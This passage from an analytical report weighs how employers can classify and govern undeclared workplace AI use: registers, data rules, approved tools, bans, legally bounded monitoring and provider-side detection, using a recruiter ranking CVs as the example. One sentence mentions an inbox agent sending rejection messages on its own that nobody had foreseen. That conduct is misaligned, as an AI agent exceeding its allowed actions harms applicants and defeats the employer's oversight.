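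The selection also affects premise 4, because only some kinds of error can produce an incident. If a chatbot's tier is too low, somebody may get hurt and a regulator may investigate. If the tier is too high, an employer might do needless paperwork or forbid staff from using the chatbot to tidy up their emails, but no regulator will publish a report about that. Documented incidents would therefore suggest that tiers are too low even if most errors put tools in tiers that were too high.

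## Ways to classify and govern use that was never declared

An employer can't tell from other companies' incidents whether its own recruiters use a chatbot to rank applicants. It can ask its staff, limit the data they enter, offer them a better tool, forbid other tools, monitor their use, or rely on the chatbot's provider to notice. Studies of these remedies mostly measure which tools people use. Hardly any measure whether people use them for high-risk tasks, which matter most in a tier scheme.

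### Registering uses and protecting people who declare them

A typical register has one line for the company's approved assistant. A register of uses would have separate lines for drafting job advertisements, formatting CVs and ranking applicants, each with its own tier. This would mainly correct misclassified uses, but it would also cover unclassified ones if people declared them.

For each use, the employer needs to know the task, whom it affects and what happens to the output. The first question on the form could be whether the AI scores, ranks or selects people, which a recruiter can answer without knowing any law. Each entry also needs a review date, because a use can change. Futurium's *From “Shadow AI” to Structured Risk Governance*, a post on a discussion site run by the European Commission, describes "operational drift", in which a tool that staff adopted for summarising internal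 notes gradually begins to inform sensitive decisions.

Getting people to fill in the form is harder. *Manage unapproved AI use*, guidance from the Australian government, advises that staff need to feel safe disclosing their AI use and want to be sure it won't count against them. That makes sense, but the guidance cites no evidence that protecting staff increases disclosure, and nobody seems to have compared employers that offer protection with those that don't. The Victorian families department got only ten replies to its email about ChatGPT, so a friendly request alone may achieve little.

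An employer can promise not to discipline the recruiter for past use, but it can't decently promise to keep her shortlist, because the applicants she rejected never agreed to an amnesty. If she declares the ranking before the interviews, somebody has to reread the eighty CVs.

Reviewing declarations also takes time. If each of the 400 undeclared users in the hypothetical company declared five uses, and each review took ten minutes, the reviews would take about 333 hours. The opening question would reduce this a lot, since most uses don't involve scoring or selecting people.

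Some employers may hesitate for a worse reason, which is that they would prefer not to know. If an employer registers the recruiter's use of the chatbot to rank candidates and lets it continue, there is a dated record of that decision. This strengthens the case that the employer has changed the chatbot's purpose and become a provider under Article 25 of the AI Act.

### Rules about data and access

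An employer can forbid staff from pasting personal data into outside AI tools without knowing what they use those tools for. Such a rule reduces data risk but doesn't correct the risk tier assigned to a use. The employer needs to know which of its data is sensitive and, to enforce the rule, needs software that recognises this data when it leaves the organisation.

Sometimes entering information into an AI tool is enough to cause harm. *Governing Bring Your Own AI* (Bello and Hastings, 2026) describes a US ruling that attorney-client privilege didn't protect the case strategy a defendant had entered into a consumer AI assistant. A rule against entering such material would have covered this case, whatever the defendant wanted the assistant to do with it.

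The figures on enforcement come from Netskope, which sells software for controlling what staff upload. Its *Cloud and Threat Report* for 2026 analysed customers' traffic and found that the average organisation detected 223 violations of its data policies a month in generative AI tools. Half of organisations had no enforceable data policies for these tools. Detected violations had doubled in a year while prompts had grown sixfold, so detected violations per prompt had fallen by about two thirds. These counts can't show whether people have become more careful or, as Netskope thinks, organisations are failing to detect many violations.

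Data rules can't replace an assessment of the task. *Shadow AI in Organisations* proposes rating each unsanctioned use on five dimensions. An employer can judge four of them without knowing the task: how sensitive the data is, how transparent the tool's processing is, which department uses it, and how much the tool depends on an outside company. The fifth, how much the output influences decisions, depends on the task.

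A recruiter could follow a rule about what data can go into a chatbot by deleting the names from CVs, and still have the chatbot rank the applicants. The same rule would stop her from pasting in complete CVs to tidy up their formatting, which is harmless apart from the data it shares. Futurium's post suggests an additional rule against using AI in high-risk domains without documented human review. That would cover the ranking, but it depends on the purpose of the use, so somebody would have to recognise the ranking as high-risk.

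Access rules are more useful for AI agents, because an agent can act only through the accounts and tools it can reach. The employer could let an agent read the recruitment inbox but require a person to approve every outgoing message. This would have stopped the inbox agent from sending rejections on its own, even though nobody had foreseen them. It wouldn't stop the agent from showing the recruiter a ranking. The employer also can't deny the recruiter herself access to the CVs, since she needs them for her job.

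### An approved tool as good as the public ones

*Shadow AI in Swedish Health Care* found that physicians used unauthorised AI, including for clinical decisions, mainly to make up for a lack of approved, accessible tools. Providing an approved tool may not be enough to prevent such use. In a survey reported in Journal of Accountancy's *Lurking in the shadows*, 52% of employees said their employer provided approved AI tools, but only 33% said the tools fully met their needs.

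Netskope again has the closest thing to before-and-after evidence. Between October 2024 and October 2025, the share of generative AI users in its customers' traffic with personal accounts fell from 78% to 47%, while the share with accounts managed by their organisation rose from 25% to 62%, according to TechCentral.ie's *Risky shadow AI use remains widespread* (2026). This fits the idea that people switch when their employer gives them an account, but Netskope had no comparison group, and many other things changed during that year.

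The share of users with personal accounts fell, but their number probably rose, because the total number of users in the average organisation tripled. For every 100 users at the start, about 78 had a personal account. A year later there were about 300 users, and about 141 of them (47%) had one. The calculation is rough because it combines averages from different organisations, but it suggests that managed accounts mostly went to new users. The share of people who used both kinds of account rose from 4% to 9%.

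A Danish survey has a better comparison group but a less useful outcome. Humlum and Vestergaard (2026), in *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, surveyed about 25,000 workers in 11 occupations, including HR, in late 2024. They compared similar workers in the same occupation whose employers had taken different approaches:

| What the employer did | Workers who had used a chatbot at work |
|---|---|
| No encouragement, company chatbot or training | 41% |
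| Company chatbot only | 57% |
| Training only | 69% |
| Encouragement only | 76% |
| All three | 93% |

More people therefore use AI where the employer provides it, although the survey can't prove that the tool caused the difference. Humlum and Vestergaard didn't measure whether people gave up their private accounts. The 41% doesn't measure unsanctioned use either, because an employer can allow chatbots without promoting them.

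Providing an approved tool may replace one classification error with another. The recruiter's ranking is unclassified when done in a private account. Moving it to the company's assistant would misclassify it as low-risk, because the register lists that assistant as a low-risk tool for drafting.

Besides paying for licences, a company has to check the supplier's terms, negotiate how the supplier handles data and keep the tool competitive with public ones that improve every few months. Hospitals also have to protect health records. One children's hospital launched its own chatbot for this purpose in November 2023, but *Utilization of a HIPAA-compliant large language model chatbot* notes that there is little data on how hospital staff use such tools. Rader and Brownstein (2026), in *Shadow AI and the Limits of Institutional Agility*, argue that health systems must evaluate AI faster while keeping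 the process transparent, because physicians adopt tools before anyone has assessed them.

An organisation can save effort by waiting to see which AI tools its staff like. *AI in the Shadows* (Bergh, Hörnfeldt and Schnitzer, 2026), a bachelor's thesis based on interviews with 14 people responsible for AI or related areas at seven Swedish organisations, describes one organisation that lets staff try new tools and seeks a formal agreement when a tool becomes popular. This is a sensible way to buy software but a poor way to find high-risk uses, because a single recruiter can rank eighty people with a tool that nobody else has heard of.

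### What the model of bans assumes

Canale and Soulis, who developed the detector for unapproved agents, write that prohibition alone doesn't solve the problem. They cite Bello and Hastings for the finding that prohibition leaves risk close to its starting level. Bello and Hastings derived this from a formula and didn't observe any workplaces with or without a ban.

Their model starts with seven kinds of technical control, such as software that blocks sensitive uploads and gateways that filter websites. The coverage score, *T*, is the share of the seven that an organisation has in place. The model then calculates a "framework gap", the part of the risks that existing AI governance frameworks can't in practice cover when employees use personal accounts:

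Gap = starting gap × (1 − 0.9*T*)

The starting gap of about 0.77 is based on the assumption that only a quarter of what the frameworks cover on paper can be enforced for personal accounts. The 0.9 is also an assumption, that a full set of controls closes 90% of the gap.

Bello and Hastings define five levels of maturity, the lowest of which is "prohibition". An organisation at this level has a written ban and no technical controls, so *T* is zero and the gap stays at the baseline of 0.77. At the highest level, it has all seven controls and the gap falls to about 0.08. If an organisation backed its ban with a web gateway that blocked chatbots, *T* would be 1/7 and the gap about 0.67, but this would no longer count as pure prohibition in the model.

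The researchers varied the assumed enforceability from 15% to 40%, and the gap still shrank at every step up the scale. They acknowledge that the model's design guarantees this result. They describe the model as directional rather than empirical and leave testing to future work. The model can illustrate that a written ban doesn't physically stop an upload, but it can't show whether bans work, because it has no variable for how many people obey a ban or how many hide their use because of one.

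### Do bans reduce use or hide it?

A ban tries to remove the uses that the register misses without classifying them, so it needs no information about their purpose. Even employers that dislike bans usually forbid something, and most official advice combines restrictions with alternatives. Wiewiórowski, the European Data Protection Supervisor, recommends clear policies, blocks on unapproved AI websites, rules against sensitive uploads, limits on installing software and continuous training. He calls approved platforms that meet staff needs the most effective way to discourage unapproved ones. He gives no data to support these recommendations, although they fit together reasonably well.

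Opponents of restriction argue that it drives AI use further out of sight. Canale and Soulis say that an employer that blocks what it can't see pushes people towards personal devices and loses even its partial view. Their detector therefore only shows users a notice that names the approved alternatives. Goyal (2026) makes a similar argument in *Cracking down on shadow AI is making your business less secure*. So did several of the Swedish interviewees, one of whom told Bergh and colleagues, "if we say no, people will do it anyway, full stop". These are the opinions of people who manage AI or sell technology. Another interviewee thought his organisation's openness had reduced shadow AI, but added that he might have to admit he was wrong in a year or so.

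*"Game Changer" or "Overenthusiastic Drunk Acquaintance"?* (2025), a study of blind and low-vision software professionals, offers some direct evidence that workers hide their AI use. Eight participants had employers that banned generative AI, and some of them admitted to using it secretly. Three participants in the study used it on their personal laptops. Eight people are too few to estimate a general rate, and they had unusually strong reasons to ignore the ban. One explained that without AI, reading the chat during a meeting means pressing a series of buttons while everyone waits. For such employees, a ban can also take away something close to an assistive device.

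Informal warnings don't seem to stop people either, though they are about the weakest form of prohibition. TechRadar's *'Shadow AI becomes a massive enterprise liability'* reports that in PagerDuty's survey, 53% of office professionals had received informal guidance or feedback telling them to stop using unapproved AI, and that many carried on.

Studies of national restrictions have larger samples. Bao, Sun and Teplitskiy (2024), in *Where there's a will there's a way*, trained software to recognise ChatGPT's typical vocabulary, such as "delve", in the abstracts of scientific preprints. They found more ChatGPT use in countries where it wasn't legally available, most of it in China. Non-native English speakers have more reason to use ChatGPT, but the difference remained among Asian countries where English isn't an official language. The restrictions didn't prevent use, though they may have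 reduced it. Unlike an employee who breaks a workplace ban, a scientist who evades OpenAI's country list doesn't risk dismissal for it.

Other evidence suggests that restrictions do change behaviour. When Italy suddenly banned ChatGPT in 2023, *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024) compared software developers there with developers in other European countries, over 36,000 in all. The ban affected the quantity and quality of the Italian developers' output, which suggests that not everyone circumvented it. The effect is also evidence that a ban has drawbacks. In Denmark, *The unequal adoption of ChatGPT exacerbates existing inequalities among workers* (2024) surveyed 18,000 workers and found that employer restrictions often held people back from using ChatGPT.

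Netskope considers blocking very effective. Nine in ten organisations in its data block at least one AI app, and the average number of AI apps in use rose only from six to eight while the number Netskope tracks grew from 317 to more than 1,600. But most of the new apps might have attracted few users even without blocking. The recruiter also needs only one chatbot, and Netskope's app count doesn't measure her use of the one on her phone.

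*Chat First, Worry Later* (Nirschl, Glas and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey, conducted around the start of 2024, of 224 people in Europe who used ChatGPT for work. Those whose organisation had a policy on generative AI knew more about how ChatGPT handles data, though knowledge was low overall. The type of policy made no detectable difference to how people used ChatGPT. The survey can't show that bans fail, because people who stopped using ChatGPT after a ban weren't in the sample.

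Both sides of the dispute are probably right about some employees. A ban may lead casual users to give up AI and those who depend on it to hide their use, so the effect on a tier scheme depends on which group has the high-risk tasks. Suppose the hypothetical company could find 40% of its 20 undeclared high-risk users by searching, leaving 12 undetected. If a ban cut the number of high-risk users to 15 but made them so careful that the company could find only 10%, an average of 13.5 would remain undetected. If the ban cut the number to 10, with the same 10% found, 9 would remain undetected. No study seems to have measured both the drop in use and the increase in hiding in the same workplace, and an employer would need both to know which case applies.

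A narrower ban could have fewer drawbacks. An employer could allow chatbots in general but forbid staff to use them to score or rank people, so the recruiter could still use one for job advertisements. This relies on her recognising when she is using it to score or rank people, which is a good argument for training. However, the AI Act now requires less training. According to Canale and Soulis, the July 2026 amendments replaced the duty to ensure sufficient AI literacy with a duty to support its development.

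### Monitoring staff within the law

Monitoring can correct both kinds of error because it can reveal that people are using an unknown tool, or using an approved tool for an unknown task. But to identify the task, the employer usually has to read what people type.

Canale and Soulis set out the legal limits on monitoring employees in the EU and in France, whose rules are among the strictest. Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), an employer needs a legal basis for monitoring. For a private company this is typically its legitimate interest in securing its systems, a basis that public authorities can't use when they carry out their official tasks. Consent rarely works, because an employee can hardly refuse. The employer must also collect only what it needs, inform employees, and, if the monitoring is likely to put their rights at high risk, assess the impact on those rights first.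 Canale and Soulis think an organisation should assume it needs this assessment for a program that scans every laptop every hour.

French law also bars an employer from using a device to collect personal information about employees without telling them first. A company with at least fifty employees must consult its works council before introducing the technology. The French data protection authority generally considers permanent surveillance excessive and expects the employer to check for less intrusive options.

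Even a detector that never reads prompts can reveal a lot about people. Canale and Soulis point out that hourly records of tool activity show when each person works with an agent, so an employer also has to decide how long to keep the records and who may see them. Their interpretation of the law favours detectors like their own, which can't identify a high-risk task.

*Shadow AI in Organisations* ​favours metadata, such as which service somebody used and when, to limit the intrusion, and allows human review only of confirmed violations. This works for a forbidden website but not for the recruiter's ranking in the company's assistant, where nobody can confirm the violation without looking at the conversation. An employer could have software search prompts for requests to score or rank people and let a reviewer read only those. The software would still process everyone's prompts, and it might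 itself be high-risk, because Annex III of the AI Act also covers AI that monitors and evaluates workers' behaviour.

The evidence on results is thin. Netskope's figures show that monitoring finds data violations. Canale and Soulis propose testing their detector on real employees after the necessary information and consultation, and reporting only totals. Neither source shows that an employer found an undeclared high-risk task in time to protect the people it affected.

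### Detection by the chatbot's provider

An employer's software can't reach a recruiter's private chatbot account on her own phone, but the chatbot's provider can. The provider could search its logs for high-risk requests or have the chatbot refuse them. Either step would also help enforce a usage policy that excludes recruitment, since paragraph 12 of the Commission's draft guidelines lets a provider exclude a use simply by saying so in its materials.

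Nirschl and colleagues note that OpenAI reserves the right to review users' prompts for possible compliance violations, so it could plausibly detect undeclared uses at work. But they mention this as a privacy risk, and it isn't evidence that OpenAI looks for employees who use its tools to rank applicants. No provider seems to have published figures on how often it finds such uses or what it does about them.

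The provider can read the request but doesn't know its setting. The eighty CVs might belong to a training exercise. Even accurate detection software would raise many false alarms, because rankings of applicants are presumably rare. Suppose 1,000 out of a million conversations rank real applicants. If the software detects 90% of these and wrongly flags 1% of the rest, it flags 900 rankings and 9,990 other conversations, so only about 8% of the flagged conversations rank real applicants.

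That makes automatic reporting unattractive. A report to the employer would disclose a private account on weak evidence, and the provider may not know who the employer is. A refusal is less drastic and can come before the chatbot has ranked anyone. It would annoy people with a legitimate reason to compare CVs, and the recruiter could rephrase her request or try another chatbot. Still, refusal is the only one of the six remedies that could interrupt a ranking on her personal phone without her cooperation.

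### What each remedy would have caught

Timing matters to the applicants because the employer can have somebody reread the CVs before the recruiter holds her interviews. Afterwards, the employer can do little more than explain what happened.

| Remedy | What it could have caught | When | How the ranking could still get through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Register of uses, with protection for staff | The ranking itself | When she declares it, perhaps after the interviews | She forgets, or sees nothing worth declaring |
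| Data rules, with software that checks uploads | Eighty CVs leaving the company | As she pastes them in | She removes personal details or uses her phone |
| Good approved tool | Nothing directly, but it could keep a log | When somebody reads the log | The register still says "drafting" |
| Ban with a website block | Her visit to the chatbot | Before she starts | She uses her phone or an approved tool |
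| Monitoring by the employer | Her use of the tool, or the request itself on a company account | The same day at best | She uses a private account on her phone |
| Detection by the provider | The request, on any device | Before the answer, if the chatbot refuses | She rephrases it or changes chatbots |

The remedies can help each other. If the company gives the recruiter a good assistant, it is more likely to be able to find her ranking, and it could use a prompt to ask what she wants to do with a batch of CVs when she uploads them. The remedies can also undermine each other. Few employees will declare their AI use under an amnesty if the IT department has just disciplined somebody because of the chatbot logs.

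### Could any remedy replace purpose-based tiers?

Employers can apply data rules, access rules and bans without knowing what people are using AI for. Data and access rules might work quite well if leaks were the only concern, but they would treat using AI to translate a CV and using it to reject an applicant alike if the same data went in. A complete ban avoids the need for tiers only if people obey it, and it also rules out harmless uses.

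The other remedies supply information that the tiers lack, which is the purpose of the AI use. A declaration describes the purpose, a log may contain it, and a provider can use a filter to guess it from the prompt. Tiers are still needed to classify ranking job applicants as higher risk than scheduling lunch breaks.

Undeclared use is usually treated, in effect, as minimal-risk. An employer could instead treat any AI use in HR as high-risk until somebody describes it, and lower the tier if the description shows that it only schedules interviews. The employer would need to know only which department is using AI, which network logs and account records often show. This default would rate more uses too high, and it wouldn't cover use on a private phone. But a recruiter who wants to format CVs with AI would have a reason to declare it, whereas under the usual default a declaration can only bring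 her more rules.
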